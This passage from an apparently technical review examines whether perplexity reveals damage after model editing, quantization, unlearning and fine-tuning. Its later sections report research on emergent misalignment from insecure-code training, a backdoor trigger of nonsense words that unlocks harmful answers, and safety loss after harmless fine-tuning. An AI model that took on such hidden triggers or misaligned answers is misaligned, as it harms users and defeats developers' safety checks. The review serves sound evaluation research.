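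Anand also edited Mistral-7B-Instruct, and gentle LoRA again harmed the model's judgement. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the increase in area ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the edits. The direction is fairly secure, because every order did more than ten times as much harm as the largest noise control.

MEMIT and aggressive LoRA both reduced Mistral's MMLU accuracy to chance with their published settings. AlphaEdit also caused Qwen to collapse, so three of the five combinations of model and method collapsed. The edits succeeded every time and the usual check on unrelated answers looked normal, so neither measure revealed the damage. Yang and colleagues had found the same problem two years earlier.

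The margins come from a choice between two fixed answers, which isn't how people use an assistant, so Anand ran a second test with open-ended answers and a real search program. For every question, the search returned one correct document, one outdated document and one deliberately misleading document, and every model received the same documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent for the unedited model to 47.1 per cent with gentle LoRA, 45.4 per cent with MEMIT and 2.9 per cent with AlphaEdit. MEMIT had by far the lowest perplexity of the three edited models but was slightly less accurate than gentle LoRA.

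This was a stress test, since ordinary searches don't always return three documents that contradict one another. The paper also reports that ranking five versions of the model by harm score gives the right order of retrieval accuracy, although the figures for MEMIT and gentle LoRA differ slightly in the opposite direction. Predicting which individual facts would fail was harder. The margins helped somewhat for LoRA, but for MEMIT they were barely better than guessing. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether to release a model, but much less useful for deciding which of its answers to distrust.

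### Rare words in compressed models

Perplexity should be especially likely to miss the loss of knowledge that rarely comes up in ordinary text. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, studied one example, the meanings of rare English words. They compared published versions of 27 models at various precisions, all in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. The models had 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest files used about 2.6 bits per weight.

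The researchers gave each model two tests on 429 words such as "pusillanimous". In the first, the model had to write three sentences on a given topic that included the word, and it passed if the word appeared. In the second, it had to define the word in one sentence, and a program checked the definition against a list of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases. Two other language models also graded all of the roughly 98,000 definitions, and the losses measured from their grades were within about 2.5 percentage points of the program's on average.

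The language model Granite-4.0-H-1B originally defined a dirge as a mournful song. When quantized to 2.6 bits per weight, it answered that the term was "not recognized as an official English word" and might be a misspelling of "dire". It still used the word in every sentence it was asked to write. In one, the writer decided "to take a dirge through Europe", and in another, a doctor prescribed a dirge to a patient.

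The compressed model got full marks for those sentences. The first test is very easy because the prompt supplies the word and nobody checks whether the sentence makes sense. It is meant to show how normal the output can look, to someone unfamiliar with the word, even when the model has lost the word's meaning.

The researchers measured perplexity on WikiText for some of the models. These are results at about 2.6 bits per weight:

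| Model | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Change in words used | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.71 → 11.16 | 44.7% | −4.1% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 11.80 → 17.42 | 47.6% | −2.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth's copy) | 15.14 → 29.34 | 93.7% | −11.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.04 → 21,797 | about 2,400-fold | −100% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Granite had almost the same rise in perplexity, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions. Granite and Llama lost the same share, but their rises in perplexity were very different. Perplexity clearly showed the damage to Qwen2.5-3B, whose output consisted of strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts.

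To check whether damage showed up first in definitions simply because defining a word is harder than using it, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with 100 common words. Granite lost 12.0 per cent of those definitions, a drop small enough to be chance. Of the words on the original list that Granite could define before compression, it lost 57 per cent in the rarest third and 37 per cent in the least rare third. Six of the eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost significantly more of their rare words than of their common ones.

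For some kinds of knowledge, rare facts may be no easier to lose than common ones. The same paper cites a study of compressed models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which accuracy fell more on questions about well-known people and things than about obscure ones.

WikiText perplexity can't reveal much about these words. The median word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English, and the perplexity test used 51,200 tokens. If the articles used these words about as often as other English does, the whole text would probably contain fewer than ten occurrences of all 429 combined. Even for those, the loss would only reflect how well the model predicted the word, not whether it knew what the word means.

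Perplexity still tracked the loss of definitions better than the comparison between Granite and Qwen2.5-7B suggests. Across nine sets of compressed files, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. Perplexity also correctly ranked two independently made copies of Llama-3.2-1B. It rose by 158 per cent in the copy that lost 61 per cent of its definitions, and by 94 per cent in the copy that lost 44 per cent. But the same rise in perplexity can accompany different losses in different models, so a limit chosen on one model may be far too loose for another.

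The loss depended heavily on model size. At the lowest precision available, models under 2 billion parameters lost between 20 and 67 per cent of their definitions, while most of those above 3 billion lost at most 14 per cent.

A developer can't safely extrapolate within a single model either. Granite's perplexity rose smoothly as the number of bits fell, but the quality of its definitions held up until the last step and then dropped sharply. Someone extrapolating from the definitions at 3 bits, where a moderate rise in perplexity had done no harm, would not have predicted that drop.

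Singh and colleagues suggest that compression preserves a model's ability to use a word because GGUF files keep more precision in the matrices that handle the input and output vocabulary than in the layers between them, where the model would have to put a definition together. That's plausible, but they didn't examine the weights.

### Blurred features inside a model

Another way to look for hidden damage is to compare the model's internal activations before and after an update. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each token as it reads. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original list accurately while using as few entries as possible. These entries, called features,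 often match something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a writing style, and researchers use them to study what a model is doing.

Duan applied this to Gemma-2-2B, using a 16,384-feature sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The original and compressed models read the same 500,000 tokens. For each of the 7,144 features that were active on more than one token in a thousand, Duan calculated the correlation between its strength in the original model and its strength in the compressed one. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

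| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while about 1,340 features degraded. Judged by perplexity alone, the 7-bit model would look better than both the 8-bit model and the original.

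The perplexity improvement is the least reliable part of this result, because the original model's perplexity was implausibly high and the change measured at 6 bits switched sign when the scoring windows changed. The feature results are more reliable, since Duan compared the two models on identical tokens and the comparison doesn't depend on how the perplexity test divides the text.

This doesn't show that the 7-bit model behaves worse, because Duan ran no tasks on the compressed models and didn't alter any features to see whether the output changed. The number of features that count as degraded also depends on the cut-off. For Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 80 per cent of features survived 6-bit rounding with a cut-off of 0.8, but only 44 per cent with a cut-off of 0.95.

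The result also depends on the layer. With the usual cut-off of 0.9, 62.4 per cent of Pythia's features survived 6-bit rounding at layer 4, compared with 99.95 per cent at layer 2.

Some of the degraded features may not have mattered much. The weakest features degraded most. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5 per cent of features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak strength, compared with 92 per cent in the quarter with the highest. Later layers may have made little use of these weak features. The compressed model might also carry the same information in a slightly different form, which a dictionary built for the original model captures poorly.

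To show convincingly that degraded features cause a specific failure in the compressed model, researchers could restore those features and see whether the failure goes away, or degrade the same features in the original model and see whether it appears. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is only that anyone who uses features from the original model to monitor or steer a model should test them again after compression, even if perplexity hasn't risen.

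### When perplexity soars and scores don't fall

Perplexity can also rise many times over with no loss in the scores it might be expected to predict. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) give the clearest example in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied twelve unlearning methods to four models to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They also measured MMLU accuracy and WikiText perplexity, which the unlearning was not meant to affect.

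Two of the methods were gradient ascent (training in reverse) and gradient difference, a variant that also trains on text the model should keep. The table also includes a third method, Obliviate, for comparison.

| Model | Method | WikiText perplexity ratio | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0.815 | 0.601 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gradient ascent | about 10 | 0.828 | 0.615 | 0.817 |
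| Qwen3-32B | Gradient difference | about 29 | 0.830 | 0.614 | 0.820 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1 | 0.698 | 0.442 | 0.663 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | about 1,000 | 0.247 | 0.266 | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient difference | about 100 | 0.247 | 0.266 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Obliviate | 1.7 | 0.700 | 0.433 | 0.665 |

On Qwen3-32B, gradient difference raised perplexity 29-fold but neither removed the hazardous knowledge nor reduced MMLU accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method raised perplexity about a hundredfold and left the model guessing on everything. Nobody could have predicted this difference in accuracy from the two perplexity ratios.

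The small gains on Qwen3-32B probably aren't real improvements. Versions that other methods had barely changed also scored about 0.82 on MMLU, so the difference from the original more likely comes from how the tests were run. The published figures are also totals, which suggest that the model still ranked the same option highest for most questions, but some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

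A multiple-choice test can miss a large rise in loss because it compares only the listed options. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and an update moves 90% of each option's probability to an irrelevant token. The options now have 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The first is still the highest, so the score doesn't change, but the loss on the correct answer has risen by 2.3 nats, equivalent to a tenfold rise in perplexity.

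If that model wrote freely, it would produce the irrelevant token nine times out of ten. The rise in perplexity would then reflect real damage that the multiple-choice score missed. Perplexity and multiple-choice scores alone don't show whether Qwen3-32B was in this state. Ataee and Triantafillou regard the damage to general text as real but small. A developer who saw a tenfold rise should read some of the model's writing before dismissing it as a false alarm.

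Obliviate is a milder case. It raised Llama's perplexity by 70 per cent, but no score in the table fell by a full percentage point.

The same experiments include the opposite error, in which perplexity missed damage. Adaptive-RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted text, left Llama's WikiText perplexity unchanged to one decimal place, but MMLU accuracy fell from 66.3 to 60.4 per cent. Accuracy fell most in subjects close to the removed material, from 77.5 to 47.5 per cent in virology and college biology and from 75 to 30 per cent in computer security. Those scores move in steps of 2.5 and 5 points, so the tests probably had only about 40 and 20 questions, but drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

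A better probe text would have revealed the damage, because perplexity rose about 100,000-fold on text from the fields whose knowledge the model was meant to keep.

Even on well-chosen text, the size of the rise in perplexity was a very poor guide to the damage. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, raised Llama's perplexity on the same neighbouring text by a factor of about 10²⁸, but accuracy fell by only 5 points in each neighbouring subject. The other method lowered test scores much more, despite a far smaller rise in perplexity.

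Ataee and Triantafillou looked mainly inside the model instead, measuring how sensitive the loss on a given text is to each weight and how much unlearning changes that sensitivity. They used this measure to check whether each of the twelve methods had affected the target more than neighbouring material, then made the same check with accuracy scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of results had a correlation of −0.13, or practically none. This is another reason not to treat Duan's degraded features as evidence of worse behaviour.

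### Three kinds of error

The cases fall into three groups, each of which calls for a different response.

| Error | What happens | Cases | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed damage | An ability declines, but perplexity stays within the limit | Llama-3.1-8B after Adaptive-RMU, with WikiText as the probe text; perhaps 7-bit Gemma, if its degraded features matter | Test the ability directly, and add probe text close to the update |
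| Unidentified damage | Perplexity rises, but the size of the rise doesn't show what the model has lost or how much | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 1,000 edits; Granite's rare words | Run specific tests before accepting any rise |
| A rise without the expected loss | Perplexity rises, but the test scores hold up | Qwen3-32B after gradient ascent or gradient difference; Llama-3.1-8B after Obliviate | Read samples of the model's writing, and test more abilities |

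Missed damage is the most dangerous kind for anyone who relies on a rollback rule, because nothing prompts them to look further. A strict rule handles unidentified damage well, since it discards the update whatever went wrong. Unidentified damage becomes a problem when the developer accepts some rise in perplexity, or uses perplexity to choose between updates that have all raised it.

When perplexity rises without the expected loss of ability, that finding is always provisional because it depends on which abilities the developer has tested. Gentle LoRA nearly tripled perplexity but left the MMLU score unchanged, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have found no loss. Testing how the model handles conflicting documents revealed that something was wrong.

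## Changes in values and safety behaviour

An update can leave a model's knowledge intact and still make the model help with dangerous requests, lie or give reckless advice. Perplexity on encyclopedia text could easily miss such a change. This claim about perplexity rests mostly on reasoning, because almost nobody has measured perplexity in the affected models, but parts of it have experimental support.

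### Why ordinary text may not show the change

The first token of a model's reply can determine whether it refuses a request. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" the rest of the time, and an update swaps these probabilities. On a refusal of 200 tokens, the loss on the first token rises by ln 9, or 2.2 nats. If the other tokens are as predictable as before, the average loss per token rises by only 0.011 nats, which is within the budget of 0.020 used in earlier examples. Yet the model now grants most of the requests it used to refuse. The loss on an encyclopedia article would rise even less, because the article contains no refusals.

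In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a switch of this kind inside a chat model they had fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. They gave it harmful requests and estimated, at each layer, which first token the model would produce. The signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase could cut the success rate of harmful requests by 50 per cent without changing the weights.

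The change may also appear only in conversations. A model could learn to behave differently after chat markers, which plain text lacks, while still predicting plain text as well as before.

Narrow fine-tuning can also affect a model's predictions on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. The differences often revealed the training topic, even in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. In some models trained to believe false facts, cancelling the difference lowered the loss on pretraining text, so the difference had been making general predictions worse. The researchers didn't run this test on the misaligned models.

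In the same study, mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace that fine-tuning left, but most of the false belief survived in two of three models. This mixing, called replay, is the usual remedy for forgetting. It might therefore keep perplexity low while leaving in place something the model should not have learned.

Finally, the change may affect only certain requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, built an extreme case by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words, each with a harmful answer, and on 100 safety examples without those words. The model's answers received the worst harmfulness grade for 4.2 per cent of harmful requests without the nonsense words and 63.3 per cent with them. Even a direct safety test would have missed most of the problem if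 its requests didn't include those words.

### The nearest measurements

No published study seems to report ordinary perplexity on general text for a model that became less safe through fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski found that a Llama 2 chat model refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but measured how much the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed, not its perplexity.

The closest perplexity figures come from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). The KV cache holds intermediate results for the tokens a model has already read, and quantizing the cache stores it with fewer bits to save memory. This does not change the weights, so the result is only an analogy for a weight update. The paper reports that alignment had already collapsed in most of the 11 models at settings where WikiText-103 perplexity was still near its original level.

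With a 6-bit cache, perplexity changed by less than 1 per cent in ten of the models, but in the other, Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 6.52 to 1,803. With a 4-bit cache, perplexity in the same ten rose by between 1.6 and 19 per cent, and a limit of 0.020 nats would have rejected all of them except Gemma-2-9B. How much a strict limit would have helped depends on the number of bits at which each model's alignment failed.

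*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) compresses both weights and activations to 4 bits. Its method made the compressed models safer with almost no effect on perplexity or task accuracy. Two compressed copies of a model can therefore have similar perplexity on general text but differ in safety. An earlier compression study, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), advised developers to always measure and report both.

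### When emergent misalignment appears

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't arise with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational. The code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered as much as the code itself.

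In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained the same models on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would take a gun and go after the person.

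A model counted as misaligned if its average score was significantly below that of its secure-code counterpart. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three other models met it in one run. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, but so few models were affected that the largest ones could account for most of that correlation.

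In a separate replication with GPT-4o, the insecure-code model scored 77.0 per cent for alignment and the secure-code model scored 90.4 per cent. On a standard test of harmful requests, they refused 98.1 and 99.0 per cent respectively, so a developer who checked only refusals would have noticed almost no difference. The drop in alignment also varied by question, from 32 points when the researchers asked the model for its wish to only 2 when a user complained about a husband.

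Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 steps of training to find out when the open models got worse. They looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its twin, and measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Task learned by the last "safe" step, first run | Task learned by the last "safe" step, second run |
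|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 96.6% (step 24) | 75.1% (step 12) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% (step 8) | 100% (step 8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no significant misalignment | 87.2% (step 28) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant misalignment | 100% (step 32) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant misalignment | 98.5% (step 36) |

In five of the seven cases, stopping at that step would have avoided measurable misalignment while the model still learned at least 90 per cent of the task. This is the best evidence that early stopping can protect a model's values, but it doesn't support using perplexity to decide when to stop, because the stopping points came from behavioural tests. Finding them also required a matching model trained on secure code for comparison at every checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein note that validation loss tracks progress on the task but doesn't reflect the decline in alignment.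 They don't report perplexity on general text, so nobody knows whether a perplexity limit would have stopped any of these runs in time.

Some models labelled "safe" may also have been affected, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its twin but counted as unaffected because the result was too noisy, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02.

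Early stopping may have only hidden the misalignment in some models. Under system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained version and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure-code twin. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its twin. Under an "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the fully trained version and 36 per cent for the twin.

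The timing also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned before completing 90 per cent of the fall in training loss. This is partly because the alignment test includes questions about safety and harm, which are close to the training material. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that misalignment usually grew steadily as loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on financial advice, and none kept the model clearly better aligned while it learned as much. Late onset therefore seems specific to the insecure-code experiments, and developers shouldn't count on it elsewhere.

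Behavioural tests can also give conflicting results. In the code experiments, 15 runs declined in alignment or truthfulness, but only five declined in both.

Schreiber and Goldstein could not access GPT-4o's checkpoints through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default instead. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance, and the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

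Surface features of the data complicate all these results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. They also found that controlling for response length removed most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little good training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped sharply when advice was rewritten as code, or code as advice, with the content unchanged.

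### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness grade to 31.8 per cent of 330 harmful requests. Adding 250 safety examples to the training data lowered this to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. The fine-tuned models in the study remained competent at harmless tasks, so a test of ability would have done little to reveal the loss of safety.

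Fine-tuning on mathematics can have a similar effect. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on several sets of problems and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. (Schreiber and Goldstein cite this paper as "Rim et al.", but RIM is its abbreviation for reasoning-induced misalignment.) Four were dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and four were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. The table gives the average change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

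| Training data | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculations | +1.58 | +0.29 |
| Moderately hard problems | +2.17 | −0.26 |
| GSM8K word problems | +6.51 | +3.60 |
| Long GSM8K solutions without mental shortcuts | −2.94 | +6.44 |
| Long GSM8K solutions with mental shortcuts | +12.85 | +16.77 |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. After training on GSM8K, the change ranged from a drop of 0.42 points in one model to a rise of 14.18 in another. The last row shows the most consistent effect, with increases in all eight models. The solutions in that training data contained no harmful material, but they demonstrated lazy habits such as confirming a first guess without checking it. When Yan and colleagues trained models on the same kind of input with answers that only required copying, the rate hardly changed, so exposure to the wording of mathematics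 problems doesn't explain the harm.

Guo and colleagues needed far less data. In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly every harmful request answered 85.7 per cent of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell by only about 10 per cent. That loss is still noticeable, and perplexity might have risen with it. A developer could have seen a modest rise, attributed it to ordinary forgetting, and released a model that had lost most of its safeguards.

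It is hard to predict which harmless training examples will weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces safety loss to particular training examples and finds that the suspected ones often involve failed tool use, arithmetic word problems, or coding answers given without discussion. But Guo and colleagues found that random examples did about as much damage as those chosen for conflicting with safety training. Removing the worst examples may help, but the rest aren't necessarily safe.

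How new the answers are to the model seems to matter more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training a model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions did much less harm than training it on the human-written answers. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with forgetting, and in their experiments the model's own answers had much lower perplexity. Perplexity on the training data might therefore give some warning of safety loss too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

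### Telling misalignment from lost ability

A damaged model may give a terrible answer because it can no longer interpret the question. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence on misalignment, describes a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.9 per cent) were misaligned, a higher rate than some studies have found after training on insecure code. But nearly a quarter of the answers were incoherent, and the paper acknowledges that the result can't distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

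Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found the same mixture of misaligned and incoherent answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 4.0 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned and 19.0 per cent were incoherent. Perplexity may well rise in such a model, but the rise could come mostly from the incoherence.

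*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark that measures these effects separately. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning, and leaves out test items from the same field as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice can be expected to give more of it.

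Two language models grade each answer separately for coherence and for the behaviour in question. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers. Refusals count as good outcomes when the item asks for something harmful. They are excluded when the item has a correct answer that the model should give, so a model can't lower its hallucination rate just by refusing to answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are incoherent, 30 are refusals and 10 are misaligned. The rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent, for dangerous content and 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, for hallucination.

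A less capable model can give wrong answers that are still fluent, so removing incoherent answers doesn't rule out a loss of ability. EMERGE therefore measures ability separately. For 12 of its 13 training sets, it also includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers.

Domingues and colleagues applied the benchmark to eight open models and found almost no misalignment in the controls, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's values, at least with their fairly gentle LoRA settings. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. Each result comes from a single training run, a weakness given how often Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs disagreed.

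### Measuring likelihood on the right text

Likelihood can detect changes in values if the text contains the behaviour in question. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then scored fixed pairs of answers to the same prompts, one aligned and one misaligned. For each pair, they calculated

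margin = average ln p per token of the misaligned answer − average ln p per token of the aligned answer

and subtracted the original model's margin from the fine-tuned model's. A positive shift means that fine-tuning made the misaligned answer relatively more likely. They used 50 "discovery" pairs to study the models' internal workings and kept 10 others for validation.

| Result | Medical | Finance | Sports |
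|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, discovery pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Discovery pairs with a positive shift | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Average shift, validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Validation pairs with a positive shift | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Misaligned answers when writing freely | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

A shift of 0.448 means that the ratio of the aligned answer's perplexity to the misaligned answer's rose by a factor of e^0.448, or 1.57. This is a large signal, and measuring it requires no text generation or judge.

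However, the pairs favoured a strong effect, because the medical model wrote both answers in every pair and the researchers selected them for coherence and clear differences in alignment. Answers from other sources might show a weaker effect. The finance and sports models shifted about as much as the medical one, which is reassuring because they had written none of the text. But all three models started from the same small base model and were tested on the same ten validation pairs, so the 27 positive results out of 30 are not independent.

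Haseeb and Tahir caution that the margin doesn't directly estimate how often a model will misbehave. On nine further prompts, the fine-tuned models' average margins between the two answers were close to zero, from −0.022 to 0.013, yet 39 to 51 per cent of the answers they wrote freely were misaligned. A developer who checked only whether each model favoured the misaligned answer would have passed two of the three. The change in margin from the original model is the more useful signal.

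Misaligned answers aren't essential for such a test. Kaczér and colleagues scored ordinary, harmless conversations with an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones, counting only the loss on the replies. They ranked the conversations by

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + a small constant)

Many of the top-ranked replies were refusals, as one would expect if misaligned models refuse less often. The researchers removed the refusals, because training on them had made the models less coherent, and mixed some of the remaining top-ranked conversations into the harmful training data, equal to 5 per cent of its size. This cut emergent misalignment by an average of 94 per cent. It worked when the harmful data was insecure code, even though the misaligned models used for the ranking had been trained on medical, legal and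 security advice.

The same ranking could be used to choose a probe text for damage checks, though Kaczér and colleagues didn't use it that way. A developer would keep the refusals in this time, and score the first few tokens of each reply separately so that later tokens don't dilute a change there. The developer could also score, for comparison, a copy of the model fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts, because a new writing style can raise the loss on old replies without any change in values. The check would still miss a hidden trigger like Qi and colleagues' nonsense words unless it happened to appear in the probe text.

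## Comparing the updated model directly with the earlier one

Perplexity measures how well a single model predicts a text. A developer who still has the earlier model can also compare the two models' predictions with each other, which reveals changes that don't alter perplexity.

### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At one position in a text, it is

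KL = Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) / q(token) )

where p is the earlier model's probability, q is the updated model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The developer averages the result over every position in the probe text.

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "She made a pot of", and the text continues with "tea".

| Token | Earlier model | Updated model | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
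| tea (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.555 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.416 |

Both models give "tea" a probability of 0.5, so the loss on "tea" is 0.69 nats and perplexity stays at 2. The update swapped the probabilities of "coffee" and "soup", which were 0.4 and 0.1, so the KL divergence between the models is 0.416 nats. When sampled on this prompt, the updated model will produce "soup" four times as often as the earlier one.

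KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Changes at different positions therefore can't cancel out, though averaging over a long text can still dilute a large change at a few positions.

The divergence depends on the order of the models. If soup's probability had instead fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, with coffee gaining the difference, the divergence would be 0.149 nats, or 0.076 with p and q exchanged. The usual order, with the earlier model first, gives a high score when something that used to be fairly likely has become very unlikely under the updated model. The reverse order is more sensitive to outputs that the earlier model almost never produced, so it may be better for finding new bad behaviour.

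KL divergence takes much more storage than perplexity. For a probe text of 500,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the earlier model's probabilities fill about 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. Keeping only the 64 most probable tokens at each position, plus one combined probability for the rest, cuts this to about 200 megabytes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used this shortcut and found that the full vocabulary typically gave a divergence only 0.3 per cent larger. A developer with enough memory can avoid storing the probabilities by running both models side by side.

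A large divergence isn't necessarily bad. If an update raises the correct token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 when only two tokens are possible, the divergence is 1.76 nats, even though the prediction has only improved. Any divergence after compression is unwanted, because compression is meant to leave predictions unchanged. But fine-tuning is meant to change them, so the developer also needs the loss to tell whether they got better or worse.

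### Flips

Flips are easier to interpret. A flip is a question that the two models answer differently, whether or not the total score changes. Dutta and colleagues count only answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They quantized five chat models and tested them on MMLU, among other tasks. These are the results for one quantization library, bitsandbytes:

| Model | Accuracy before | 8-bit: change (points) | 8-bit: flips | 4-bit: change (points) | 4-bit: flips |
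|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 47.21% | −0.30 | 4.15% | −1.51 | 10.65% |
| Llama2-13b | 53.54% | −0.10 | 3.35% | −1.31 | 8.09% |
| Llama2-70b | 63.17% | −0.55 | 3.32% | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Yi-6b | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% | −2.07 | 10.90% |
| Yi-34b | 74.89% | +0.05 | 2.51% | −1.57 | 7.44% |

The 8-bit copy of Yi-6b had the same accuracy on MMLU as the original, to two decimal places, but 3.62 per cent of its answers had switched between right and wrong. Of the 14,042 answers, about 254 had gone from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another, 5.20 per cent of answers had changed. GPTQ, another compression method, caused fewer switches between right and wrong at 8 bits, with no more than 1.4 per cent in any model.

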